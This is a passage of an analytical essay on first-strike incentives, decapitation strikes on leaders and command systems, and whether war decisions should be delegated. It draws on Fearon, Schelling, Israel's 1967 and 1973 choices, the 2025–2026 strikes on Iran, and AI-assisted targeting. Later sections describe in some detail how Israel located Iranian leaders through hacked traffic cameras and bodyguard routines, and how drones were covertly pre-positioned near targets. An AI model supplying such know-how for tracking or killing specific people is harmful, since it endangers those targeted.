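The left side of the inequality is the difference that striking first makes to A's chance of winning. Peace is possible only if this difference is no greater than the two states' combined costs of war. The table shows four cases in which each state's cost is 0.15, so the difference must not exceed 0.30.

| Case (invented numbers) | A wins if A strikes first | A wins if B strikes first | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Room for peace |
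|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first makes no difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Moderate advantage | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Large advantage | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.45 | none |
| Same states with protected forces | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With the large advantage, A will attack if it gets less than 0.65, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.45, so every division tempts at least one of them to attack. Some divisions would still be better for both than war, but neither can trust the other to keep to one.

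The losses from war matter as much as the advantage of striking first. If each side's losses were 0.30 instead of 0.15, both sides would still accept a share between 0.50 and 0.60, even with the large advantage. A state that expects nuclear retaliation faces very high losses, so a first strike has to prevent most of the retaliation as well as improve the state's chance of winning. A successful decapitation attack might do both.

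The dangerous kind of offensive advantage is one that goes to whichever side moves first. Fearon shows that if attacking simply takes fewer resources than defending, the range of possible settlements shrinks but no problem of trust arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, leaders who care most about survival may all find war less attractive.

Fearon doubts that leaders often face a first-strike advantage so large that no settlement can hold. He thinks a smaller advantage more often makes other causes of war worse. Governments bluff about their strength and determination, and misjudge each other's bluffs. Two governments can make fairly large mistakes and still reach a settlement when the room for peace is 0.30, but if the advantage of striking first narrows it to 0.10, the same mistakes may lead one of them to demand more than the other will give.

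### Protected forces and faster decisions

In the last row of the table, both states have protected their forces. A first strike by either now destroys less of the other's army, so the difference between striking first and second falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Peace is possible again because neither state can gain as much by surprise, even though the costs of war, the states' hostility and their speed have not changed.

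Deciding faster doesn't generally achieve this. The condition doesn't depend on how long leaders take to decide, and a government that can order an attack in ten minutes instead of ten days is only better able to exploit whatever advantage it gets from striking first. Speed can help in the special case of forces that must launch before incoming missiles destroy them, because launching in time would reduce what the enemy gains by going first. But the order would have to rest on a warning that might be false, as in the seagull example. Protecting the forces reduces the enemy's gain without adding that risk. Schelling likewise argues that if retaliatory forces could survive an attack, there would be less temptation to strike and less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm.

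Schelling also calculated how quickly a first strike can become harder as the defender adds missiles. Suppose that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. The enemy fires everything at once and can't check which targets it has hit. If the state has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire about 200 to cut them to 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire two at each, or about 800 in total. If it has 800, the enemy must fire three at each, or about 2,400. Schelling concluded that a higher limit on missile numbers might be more stabilising than a lower one. He also argued that 200 bombers safe from attack could be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

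Schelling even suggested that the United States might want Soviet missile submarines to be hard to find, because an enemy confident that its forces would survive has less reason to attack in a panic. His argument concerns weapons, and a surviving submarine still needs a valid order from someone who has also survived. But it means that a government worried about surprise should look for ways to help its forces and command survive longer before it tries to speed up its decisions.

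### Counting the wars

Fear of an imminent attack has rarely been the main reason for starting a war, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter's 1995 article "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth". Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that broke out primarily because the attacker expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

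Reiter's explanation was mainly political. A government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies, foreign sympathy and support at home. Leaders who expect an attack often decide that these losses outweigh the military gain, so they wait.

Even the three accepted cases are open to dispute. Fearon points out that the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons before July, and that first-strike advantages did not become a concern until late in the crisis. Even then, the political disadvantages of moving first weighed against them. Mao Zedong feared that American forces would carry the war into China, but he also wanted to save North Korea, and Washington had no plan to invade China. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, cites the same three wars and finds only Israel's 1967 attack clearly justified as pre-emption.

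Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 29 per cent, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. The share ranged from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. This later count is higher than Reiter's, but preventive wars, which governments start because they expect to be weaker later, probably make up most of the difference.

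Lindley used existing databases rather than reading the decision-makers' papers for each war. The databases classify states as revisionist, meaning that they want to change the existing order, or as supporters of the status quo. He counted a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a status quo state attacked a revisionist one, reasoning that the attacker must have felt compelled to. The rule is rough, since a status quo state might also start a war to rescue an ally. Lindley acknowledges that he cannot reliably separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones, because the databases contain no usable information about how soon the attacker expected to be attacked.

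Lindley's figures suggest that defensive motives for attacking first have become more common, rising from 15 to 18 per cent of wars between 1815 and 1900 to 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. The states that began these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas revisionist attackers were at least twice as strong as their victims. Lindley reads this as a sign of desperation. That desperation could come from expecting an imminent attack, but long-term decline would explain it at least as well.

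Research is no more conclusive on the wider theory that military advantages for the attacker lead to war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) found decidedly mixed support for it. The logic of pre-emption could still be right, but the evidence suggests that governments have rarely faced an extreme incentive to strike first, or have usually resisted it when they did.

### Israel in 1967 and 1973

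Israel had to decide whether to attack first twice in six years, and it decided differently each time. In mid-May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, on Israel's border, and asked United Nations peacekeepers to leave. On 22 May President Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, and its generals pressed for an attack, warning that each day of delay would increase Israel's losses in the war.

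The cabinet waited anyway while the foreign minister, Abba Eban, flew to Paris, London and Washington to see whether other countries would reopen the straits. President Johnson urged Israel not to act alone. On the night of 27 May the cabinet split evenly over going to war, and the next day it decided to wait longer. Jordan then signed a defence pact with Egypt, no international fleet formed, and Moshe Dayan joined the government as defence minister. The cabinet approved an attack on 4 June. The next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

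Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt is the best known example of successful pre-emption, and it came after about three weeks of deliberation. Israel still achieved the surprise that its air force was counting on. The wait also gave the cabinet time to learn that Washington was unlikely to punish an attack, which mattered a great deal to ministers who remembered American pressure on Israel after the Suez war of 1956. It is less certain that Egypt was about to attack. Menachem Begin, who had been a minister at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations in Sinai did not prove it, and that Israel had decided to attack. If he was right, the war was partly preventive, even though it is the clearest case of pre-emption on Reiter's list.

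In 1973 Israel had only hours to decide whether to strike first. Shortly before four in the morning on 6 October, it learned from a well-placed Egyptian source that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to mobilise the reserves fully and to bomb Syria first. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed the air strike. The prime minister, Golda Meir, heard both men at about eight o'clock. She authorised a large mobilisation but refused the strike, arguing that Israel would need American help and might not get it if it fired the first shot. The attack came just before two in the afternoon, about four hours earlier than the source had said.

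Meir faced every condition that should make pre-emption tempting. The warning was good, the attack was hours away, and her military chief wanted to strike. She still had time to hear the case for striking and reject it. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, and some Israelis have argued ever since that an air strike would have saved many of them. The United States began flying weapons to Israel in mid-October, but nobody can know whether it would have done so if Israel had attacked first.

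Military changes since 1967, as well as political costs, had weakened Israel's incentive to strike first. Israel now held the Sinai, so an Egyptian army crossing the Suez Canal would still be far from Israeli cities. Egypt had built concrete shelters for its aircraft and a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles, so Israel could not repeat its air attack of 5 June. In terms of Fearon's condition, the advantage of striking first over striking second had shrunk. Israeli leaders also overestimated how well their thin front lines would hold, which may have made it easier for Meir to wait.

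### Pressures measured in months

Leaders can feel that they are running out of time even when nobody is about to attack them. In *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, Paul (1995) distinguishes the immediate pressure of an escalating crisis from what he calls intermediate time pressure, which leaders feel when they believe that a military opportunity or an enemy's weakness will last only for a limited time. This pressure can begin before any crisis, and Paul roughly estimates that it has a strong influence for at most about three years.

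Paul links this pressure to three other causes of war: military capabilities shifting in the enemy's favour, an alliance that may soon weaken, and a war plan that depends on temporary conditions. States live with such conditions for long periods without fighting, and Paul argues that they tend to lead to war when leaders come to see the choice as "now or never". His first historical example is the Gulf War. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had argued for containing Iraq and wearing it down, which he thought might take a year or two. President Bush reportedly answered, "I don't think there is time politically for that strategy." He worried that the coalition and his support at home would fall apart.

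Bush, then, was under real pressure to act before the coalition weakened, even during the months of diplomacy before the war. Giving the decision to an officer or a machine would not have relieved that pressure. Paul drew his examples from wars that happened, so they can't show how often leaders feel the same pressure and don't go to war. They do show that a government may hurry to fight for reasons unrelated to surprise.

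### Whether a rare event must stay rare

Reiter's count is some reason to think that governments would still seldom strike first even if surprise attacks became much more effective. He found only three cases in a period that began with muskets and ended with intercontinental missiles, even though aircraft, tanks and nuclear weapons all seemed to some people at the time to give the attacker a decisive advantage. Being the aggressor remains politically damaging when weapons improve. An attacker also can't rehearse a first strike on the real enemy, so its leaders must worry that the plan will fail. Potential victims adapt too, as Egypt did after 1967.

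The opposite answer starts from the threshold in Fearon's condition. If the combined costs of war are 0.30, a settlement could still hold with a first-strike advantage of 0.29, but not with one of 0.31. If almost all past disputes were below the threshold, their peaceful outcomes are little guide to what would happen above it. For the same reason, peace during the Cold War is weak evidence. Both superpowers spent enormous sums on submarines, bombers and buried missiles because they feared a first strike, so the absence of one may show only that the precautions worked.

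Reiter's count of three wars out of 67 also leaves out the crises in which leaders feared an attack and no war followed, so it can't show how dangerous that fear is. That would require knowing how many governments felt it and what share of them then attacked. Three cases are also too few to reveal a trend.

The second answer seems logically stronger, but it depends on first strikes improving relative to defences. An attack that kills leaders, like the one on Iran in February 2026, changes that balance only if it also stops the victim's forces from fighting back or greatly reduces the attacker's losses. But governments act on what they believe the odds are. Holsti found that the leaders of 1914 feared a crippling blow that no state could then deliver. Governments that overestimate a new weapon could therefore become quicker to attack years before the weapon can do what they fear.

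## What killing leaders does to a state's power to decide and respond

The case for delegating a decision on war assumes that an attack could remove the people entitled to decide before they do so, and that nobody could then give orders in their place. American strategists worried about both possibilities in the 1980s, when they had only theory and exercises to go on. Since then, Israel has struck Iran's leadership twice, alone in June 2025 and with the United States in February 2026. Iran fought back both times, and did so sooner after the second attack, which killed its supreme leader.

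### The weak point in nuclear command

American planners had spent two decades making sure that enough missiles, bombers and submarines would survive a Soviet first strike. In a 1981 article called "Nuclear Decapitation", John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the surviving weapons would also need orders. The headquarters, radio stations and cables that would carry those orders were far fewer than the weapons and much easier to destroy. He thought that fifty nuclear warheads would probably be enough to stop the United States from directing its forces to any coherent purpose, and the Soviet Union had thousands.

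Steinbruner argued that after a decapitation attack with fifty warheads, some bomber crews, submarine officers and missile crews could still have fired on their own, and that this prospect might deter an attack. But he thought nobody could have coordinated their targets, held some of them back or told them to stop.

Weak command also gives both sides a reason to hurry. If war seems unavoidable, a state can gain a great deal by destroying the enemy's command before it loses its own, even if the weapons on both sides are safe. This raises the advantage of striking first in Fearon's condition for peace. Hermann reports that specialists generally agree both superpowers would have been safer if each had trusted its command system to survive an attack.

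A government whose command is vulnerable to attack can protect it, plan to launch before the first warheads land, or give officers authority in advance to respond. The Reagan administration spent heavily on protection, and Hermann describes a major effort still under way in 1987. In *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair traced three decades of attempts to protect command, including spare communications channels and new procedures, and still found the system vulnerable to better Soviet weapons and to the wider effects of nuclear explosions.

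Nobody has attacked a nuclear command system, so Steinbruner's estimate remains untested. The attacks on Iran used conventional weapons, but they show how one state responded after losing many of its commanders at once.

### June 2025: Iran loses its commanders

Israel began its war on Iran early on 13 June 2025 by bombing air defences, missile launchers, nuclear sites and commanders. It killed Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of the armed forces general staff, Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, and Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who ran the Guards' missile force. Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iran's nuclear sites and senior military figures* cites anonymous sources who said at least twenty commanders were killed. Hajizadeh and the heads of the drone and air defence units died in a bunker that Israel had already located, according to Gulf News' *Mossad inside Iran*.

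Khamenei survived, so Iran kept the person with the final say on war and peace. About three hours after the first strikes, he put the country on a war footing and promised punishment, according to Ynetnews' *Operation Rising Lion explained*. *Iran Update* (Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that he replaced most of the senior commanders within about 18 hours of the start of the war. Abdol Rahim Mousavi took over the general staff and Mohammad Pakpour the Guards, but it was still unclear who would succeed Hajizadeh.

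Just before the war, Iran announced that it had finished a plan for an immediate counterstrike with hundreds of missiles. Its actual response was slower and smaller. Iran launched more than 100 drones about six hours after the first strikes, and none reached Israeli airspace. Its first ballistic missiles followed at about 18 hours, in two waves totaling fewer than 100 missiles.

An Israeli official's explanation, repeated by Gulf News, was that "there was nobody to give the order". The drones count against that as a general claim, because somebody ordered the launch of more than 100 of them within six hours. It might still be true of the missiles, whose commander had died in the bunker. *Israel's Operation Rising Lion* (2025), from JINSA, an American institute that favours close military ties with Israel, lists other possible reasons. Israel may have destroyed too many launchers, Iran may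 not have had its missiles ready, or it may have been saving them. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and nobody outside Iran has been able to establish which are.

Iran's delay in responding hardly affected whether it was at war, since Israel had already started one. The delay probably mattered to the missile crews, because Israel was hunting their launchers meanwhile. Israel destroyed about 40 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles over the twelve-day war, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Of the evidence from the Iranian cases, these losses best support the claim that an order to respond could not come later. But they reduced the size of Iran's response, and Iran could still order one. The Institute's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025) counted six waves of Iranian missiles by the next morning.

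Appointing new commanders did not fully restore Iran's ability to respond. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that Iran's strikes became less coordinated and less effective as the war went on, although its strategy was meant to keep its forces working without their leaders. Some of the new commanders also served only briefly. On 17 June Israel said it had killed Ali Shadmani, four days after Khamenei put him in charge of the main war headquarters.

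### February 2026: Iran loses its supreme leader

Missiles hit Khamenei's compound at about 9:40 a.m. Tehran time on 28 February 2026, according to *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026). *Two months, two tracks* (Axios, 2026) reports that two other groups of security and intelligence officials were meeting above ground in the capital, and that the attackers hit all three gatherings at once. By the next day the known dead included Mousavi and Pakpour, whom Khamenei had promoted eight months earlier, the secretary of the Defence Council, and the head of Khamenei's military office. CBS reported that at least 40 leaders had been killed.

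Iran responded within about two hours. The Guards announced a first wave against Israel between 80 and 110 minutes after the strike, based on times in Ynetnews' *How the Israel-US assault on Iran unfolded hour by hour*. *Iran responds to USA and Israel with ballistic missile launches* (Massa, 2026) puts the first salvo two hours after the strike. Noon Post gives about one hour, perhaps because its writer counted from a later explosion.

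It is much harder to say who was in charge. Iranian officials insisted that Khamenei was alive, and early reports placed him in a secure location outside Tehran. State television announced his death on the morning of 1 March. The constitution's interim council received its third member that day and had reportedly met twice by evening. About a week later the clerical assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had been wounded in the attack, to succeed him.

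Khamenei had also made less formal arrangements. The Institute for the Study of War cites a New York Times report that he had entrusted Ali Larijani, the secretary of the national security council, with running the country. He had named Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, as a "de facto deputy" who would command the armed forces if the United States attacked. An Iranian official said Ghalibaf had already taken on a senior command role in June 2025 after the first commanders died. Both men survived the opening attack, but Israel killed Larijani on 17 March.

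| Time after the first strikes | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First drones | about 6 hours | about 2 hours |
| First ballistic missiles | about 18 hours | 1 to 2 hours |
| Supreme leader's authority | Khamenei throughout | unclear for about a day, then an interim council |
| Replacements | most top commanders within about 18 hours | interim council the next day; new supreme leader after about a week |

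The February attack therefore killed the man with the highest authority before he could decide how to respond to it, but several people who could stand in for him were still alive. They included the president and the head of the judiciary, who held two of the three seats on the interim council, and the two men Khamenei had picked.

### What the deaths changed

Iran took about a tenth as long to fire its first missiles in February as it did in June. It should have taken longer if killing leaders were what slows a state down. *Swift Iranian missile response shows regime knows it faces 'existential threat'* (Harding, 2026) quotes the analyst Tal Hagin, who thought the regime hurried because it believed its survival was at stake. *An Early Military Analysis of the Iran Operation* (Davidson, 2026) infers that Iran had target lists prepared. Iran also had easier targets in February, because the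 American bases in the Gulf are much closer than Israel.

Iran's foreign minister said that units were following instructions given beforehand. If he was right, the two-hour response may itself have been a product of delegation, which would make its speed weaker evidence against delegation. The June 2025 war is probably a better guide to how a state responds when it still waits for orders from the top. Iran did fire missiles in that war, but it took most of a day to do so.

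Iran responded quickly in February, but its attacks were scattered. It fired about 20 barrages at Israel on the first day. Most reportedly contained only two to four missiles, making them easier for defences to stop than one large salvo. In the following 24 hours, the Institute for the Study of War counted only four barrages. Its analysts suspected that Iranian units were struggling to coordinate. They also cited reports in media opposed to the regime, whose unnamed sources said some commanders had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of strikes. Noon Post instead interprets Iran's response over the same days as a sign that Iran's command was working and had improved since June.

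Figures from the United Arab Emirates suggest that a lack of orders was not Iran's only problem. The country reported that 137 missiles and 209 drones were fired at it on the first day. By the second evening it reported intercepting 165 missiles and 541 drones in total, so drone attacks had grown while missile attacks had apparently shrunk. A broken chain of command should have hindered both, whereas the bombing of launchers would have hindered mainly the missiles. Iran could also have been saving missiles for later. These are one government's wartime figures, and they cover only one of Iran's targets.

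Iran's first-day attacks in June and February are also hard to compare. The institute judged that Iran fired at Israel on a much smaller scale in February. But Iran was also firing at several other countries then, and an Israeli military correspondent counted 170 ballistic missiles in all, more than Iran fired in its first two waves in June. Iran had spread its attack more widely, whether by its leaders' decision or under their earlier plans.

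The larger decisions of the war came after Khamenei's death. Iran left ships in the Strait of Hormuz alone on the first day. By late March the strait was closed, and in mid-July President Trump was still considering a bigger offensive to force it open, according to Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026). Somebody had to keep it closed through months of bombing and bargaining, even though Iranian planners had surely thought about closing it for years. In May a Pakistani mediator was due to meet Ahmad Vahidi, the new commander of the Guards, whom Axios' *Trump met top advisers on Iran as he weighs return to war* (2026) describes as a key player in Iranian decisions.

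Before the war, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that if Khamenei died, a hardliner from inside the regime would probably replace him, according to Reuters' *Trump greenlit Iran war after Netanyahu proposed killing Khamenei* (2026). The killing changed who made Iran's decisions, and perhaps how well its forces worked together, but Iran could still make decisions afterward.

### Choosing the hour of an attack

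In February, the attacker's government was under the most obvious time pressure. Israel and the United States had been preparing for two months. In late December Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, discussed new strikes with Trump, tentatively for around May. On 14 January Trump came close to ordering an attack over Iran's killing of protesters, but began a military build-up instead. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), an account by New York Times reporters, cites several advisers who said that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before the war but had not chosen a date.

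On Monday 23 February, Netanyahu told Trump that Khamenei and his top advisers would meet in one place that Saturday. The original plan was to strike in late March or early April, according to Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026), but the two governments had also considered striking about a week before the meeting, then postponed. The CIA, which had been tracking Khamenei for months, fully confirmed the intelligence about the meeting by Thursday. Newer intelligence then suggested that it would take place on Saturday morning instead of that night, so the attackers planned an unusual daylight strike.

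At a final meeting on Thursday evening, Trump told his advisers that he thought they needed to strike. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him he could wait until 4:00 the next afternoon. Trump gave the order at 3:38, 22 minutes before the deadline and about nine and a half hours before the missiles landed. The deadline depended on the timing of a meeting in Tehran, which he did not control.

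The United States had hurried in a similar way in 2003. President George W. Bush had given Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the main air campaign was due to start two days after the deadline. On the afternoon of 19 March, the CIA reported that Saddam was probably spending the night at Dora Farms, near Baghdad. Bush approved a strike that evening, and aircraft and cruise missiles hit the site soon after the ultimatum expired. Saddam was not there, and Iraqi television showed him speaking a few hours later.

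| Washington time | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision for war | by 17 March, when Bush issued the ultimatum | disputed: weeks earlier, or 26–27 February |
| Report of the leader's location | afternoon of 19 March | 23 February, confirmed by 26 February |
| Order to strike | just after 7 p.m., 19 March | 3:38 p.m., 27 February |
| Strike on the leader | about 9:30 p.m., 19 March | about 1:10 a.m., 28 February |
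| Change to the plan | about two days earlier | about a month before the original date, but a week after a postponed one |

In 2003 the decision to go to war was clearly separate from the decision to bomb Dora Farms. Bush had publicly committed to war unless Saddam left, Congress had authorised force five months before, and an invasion army was waiting in Kuwait. The report about Dora Farms changed only when the war began and what the first bombs hit. A leader who orders an attack in three hours may have decided on war earlier, so such short times are poor evidence that governments now have to choose between war and peace that fast.

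Hurrying still caused problems. The CIA had most of a week to check the report about Khamenei but only hours to check the report about Saddam, which was wrong. In 2026 the White House gave up weeks it had planned to spend building public support. After the war started, more than 1,500 Americans asked for help leaving the region, and when reporters asked Trump why there was no evacuation plan, he said it had all happened very quickly.

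### Whether a target can tip an undecided leader

The meeting in Tehran may have changed more than the date of the attack. Three people briefed on a later call between Netanyahu and Trump told Reuters that the call, together with the shrinking chance to kill Khamenei, was a catalyst for the final order. Reuters could not establish how much this influenced Trump. According to The Jerusalem Post, much of the story that both governments followed a long-standing plan is revisionist history. The paper describes a very uncertain period and says Trump approved the attack on the Thursday, after the last talks with Iran had failed.

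The witnesses also have reasons to prefer one version of events. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the operation "had to happen anyway" and that only its timing was in question. At the time, critics were accusing Israel of dragging the United States into war, an accusation Netanyahu also had to rebut. Officials can make the war look deliberate by saying the president had already decided, or help explain why the White House had not made its case beforehand by describing an irresistible opportunity.

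Trump's conduct suggests that he could still have changed his mind. He had pulled back in January, and he and Netanyahu had postponed the earlier February date, partly because of bad weather. His envoys told him they could probably negotiate something with Iran, but that it would take months. Oman's foreign minister was in Washington on the Friday, trying to win more time.

If a leader might still change his mind, moving an attack forward also makes war more likely. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each week that he calls the attack off. If he waits five weeks, the chance that it goes ahead is

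$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If he strikes tomorrow, the chance is close to 1. These numbers are invented, and the true weekly chance may have been much lower. The opportunity only has to get him to act before something else dissuades him, even if it doesn't change his views.

There was also reason to think waiting would not have kept the United States out of the war. On 24 February Rubio told congressional leaders that Israel would probably attack with or without American help, and that Iran would then probably retaliate against American targets. If he was right, Trump was choosing between joining the first strike and being drawn in afterwards. The target would then have mattered less to whether there was a war, though perhaps still to whether the United States helped start it.

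Earlier success seems to have mattered too. On 3 January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone, and the New York Times reporters say this emboldened Trump. American analysts had told him that killing Khamenei was achievable, though the CIA's director called Netanyahu's hopes for regime change "farcical". So a fleeting target can probably tip a leader into war if he already leans towards it and has his forces in place. The evidence from Iran doesn't show that it could do the same to a leader who had not been considering war, and nothing in the Iraqi case suggests it.

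### Weak victims and nuclear-armed ones

Attempts to kill leaders have often failed. Human Rights Watch examined fifty American air strikes on Iraqi leaders in the 2003 invasion and found that none had killed its intended target. On the first morning of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, apparently so that Russia could quickly seize the capital. Ukrainian officials said that other groups had orders to kill President Zelensky. He declared martial law within hours and ordered a general mobilisation the same day. The next evening he filmed himself in the street with his prime minister and aides to show that they had stayed. After weeks of public American warnings, his government was not wholly surprised by the invasion.

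The successful cases are hard to generalise from because attackers choose which states to strike. When Iran was attacked in February, its air defences were still badly damaged from June, and the attackers said they had hit more than 2,000 targets within two days. A state with working air defences might protect its leaders better and lose fewer launchers while it worked out who was in command. But Iran also had a written line of succession, a large officer corps and eight months' experience of losing commanders. A dictatorship built around one man, with no agreed successor, could do worse even if its army were stronger.

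No attacker has yet killed the leaders of a nuclear-armed state, presumably in part because the survivors might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* places the greater danger today outside the United States, in countries whose nuclear command systems are becoming more vulnerable and which may take risky steps to protect their arsenals. If such a country took hours to respond, as Iran did, it could be too late. Ballistic missiles need about half an hour to cross between continents and much less between neighbours, so a state that kept all its weapons at a few known bases might lose them before a successor could order their use. If it had nuclear-armed submarines at sea, the successor could take a day to respond, as long as the crews could still receive the order.

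## What AI adds to surprise attacks on leaders and command systems

Israeli officials say that AI helped them track Iran's leaders before and after the attack of February 2026. People familiar with the American campaign say it also helped to choose many of the thousand or so targets hit on the first day. Tools like these could help an attacker strike with less warning, leave fewer people with the authority to decide on a response, or shorten the time in which a response would be useful, usually by destroying the forces that would carry it out.

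The first premise of the argument for delegation depends on how many people with the authority to decide remain after an attack. Warning affects that number because warned leaders can scatter or take shelter. The second premise concerns how late a reply can still be useful.

### Finding leaders

Israel tracked Khamenei partly by watching his bodyguards. The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, describes how Israel hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before the attack. One camera showed where the guards parked their cars. Algorithms helped build a file on each guard, with his address, working hours, route to work and the official he usually protected. Once analysts know which guards protect which official, the guards' parked cars can suggest that he is in a building even if no camera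 sees him.

Israel had also tracked the guards' phones, until Iran grew suspicious in 2025 and restricted their use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, the restrictions set Israel back only temporarily, because guards still checked their phones when their shifts ended.

Unnamed Israeli officials told the newspaper about a classified AI platform that searches data from hacked cameras, payment systems and internet hubs for clues to leaders' movements. Raz Zimmt, who once served in Israeli signals intelligence, said the data had always been available but had been impossible to process. These accounts all come from the Israeli side, whose officials have reason to make Iran's leaders feel watched, and the platform's error rate is not public. The Financial Times also describes methods older than modern AI, such as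 social network analysis, a mathematical way of finding important people from their contacts.

People still did much of the work of locating Khamenei. The CIA had a human source who confirmed the February meeting, and Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm a target's location. Khamenei also made himself easy to find by gathering with his closest advisers almost every week, and Israel had been monitoring those gatherings for much of the past year. He was above ground, and one person told the Financial Times that Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either of his two bunkers.

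Al Majalla's *Israel's long penetration war pays off* cites Israeli sources who claimed that Israel killed 40 top Iranian officials in five minutes. A month later, the Israeli military counted more than 250 dead, but Iran had been replacing them, often with more militant subordinates. An Israeli officer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israeli hackers had also reached Iranian databases of crisis headquarters and fallback sites. This may endanger a line of succession more than the killings do, because successors who go to those sites may be no safer than the officials they replace.

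In early March Israel bombed the Qom headquarters of the clerical assembly that chooses the supreme leader, reportedly expecting dozens of members to be there. They had met online, despite the risk of eavesdropping, and were unharmed. An Israeli official later said the aim was only to stop the meeting. If so, the strike seems to have failed. Leaders who fear eavesdropping have a reason to meet in person, as Al Majalla points out, but doing so can put them all within reach of one strike.

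Weaker states are trying similar tools. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used its AI model, Claude, to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). That falls far short of locating a president and all his successors. Israel, by contrast, had made Iran its main intelligence target in 2001.

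### Planning many strikes at once

An attacker who kills a country's leaders still has to worry about its missiles, and will want to hit launchers, radars and bases in the same few hours. Somebody must first identify and locate each target, choose a weapon and check that the strike is lawful. To plan strikes on Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that includes Claude. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. One source said it had turned weeks of planning into decisions in nearly real time. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the system also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike.

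It is hard to tell how many targets American forces would have hit without AI. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the attack was twice the scale of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003. But the two campaigns also differed in their aircraft, missiles and allies. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts Khamenei among the targets struck with Maven's help, although Israeli jets killed him and Israeli officials credit their own platform.

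Faster planning probably did little to reduce Iran's warning, because Iran could see the United States assembling its largest force in the region in two decades. It would reduce a victim's warning more if the attacker's forces were always in place, as they are along some borders. For Iran, the greater threat was to its ability to strike back, since a launcher destroyed in the first hours can't fire later.

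Even so, O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November 2026, although strikes had hit 13,000 targets in the first month. A government that could still order attacks after nine months did not have to decide within minutes whether to fight. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

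### Drones launched from nearby

Launching a weapon close to its target removes most of the warning that its flight would give. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers this way. Its agents had hidden 117 small drones in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers took to places near several air bases. The cabin roofs then opened and the drones flew out. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. People steered the drones through Russian phone networks, and Ukraine's security service said that AI took over when a drone lost its signal.

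Less than two weeks later, Israel used short-range drones, cyber attacks and missiles fired from outside Iran to destroy Iranian radars, according to the reprint in The News International. Attackers can also avoid flying a weapon to the target by hiding a bomb there, as Israel did when it killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a Tehran guesthouse in 2024.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour from five kilometres away arrives in three minutes, while the Israeli jets that attacked Khamenei came from bases two hours away. The shorter warning could stop a leader from reaching a shelter, but it wouldn't endanger a deputy in another city. Small drones also carry too little explosive to destroy a deep bunker, so they are more dangerous to people and weapons in the open.

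After the February strikes, Israel used larger drones to hunt missile launchers in Iran, which helped wear down Iran's response. Al Majalla reports that backup command channels let Iran fire its first missiles quickly, but that the drones damaged so many launchers that Iran repeatedly failed to fire 30 to 50 missiles at once. The report gives no indication that the drones chose their own targets.

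Placing drones in advance takes time and carries a risk of discovery. Ukraine said it had spent about 18 months on its operation. Radar could not have warned the Russians about drones hidden in lorries, but opening one of the lorries would have.

### Breaking into command networks

On the morning of Khamenei's death, Israel disrupted about a dozen phone towers near his compound so that callers got a busy signal and his guards could not receive a warning. The disruption only had to last minutes and cover a few streets, and no published account attributes it to AI. Cutting a government off from its forces would be much harder, and the evidence that AI could help comes mainly from tests.

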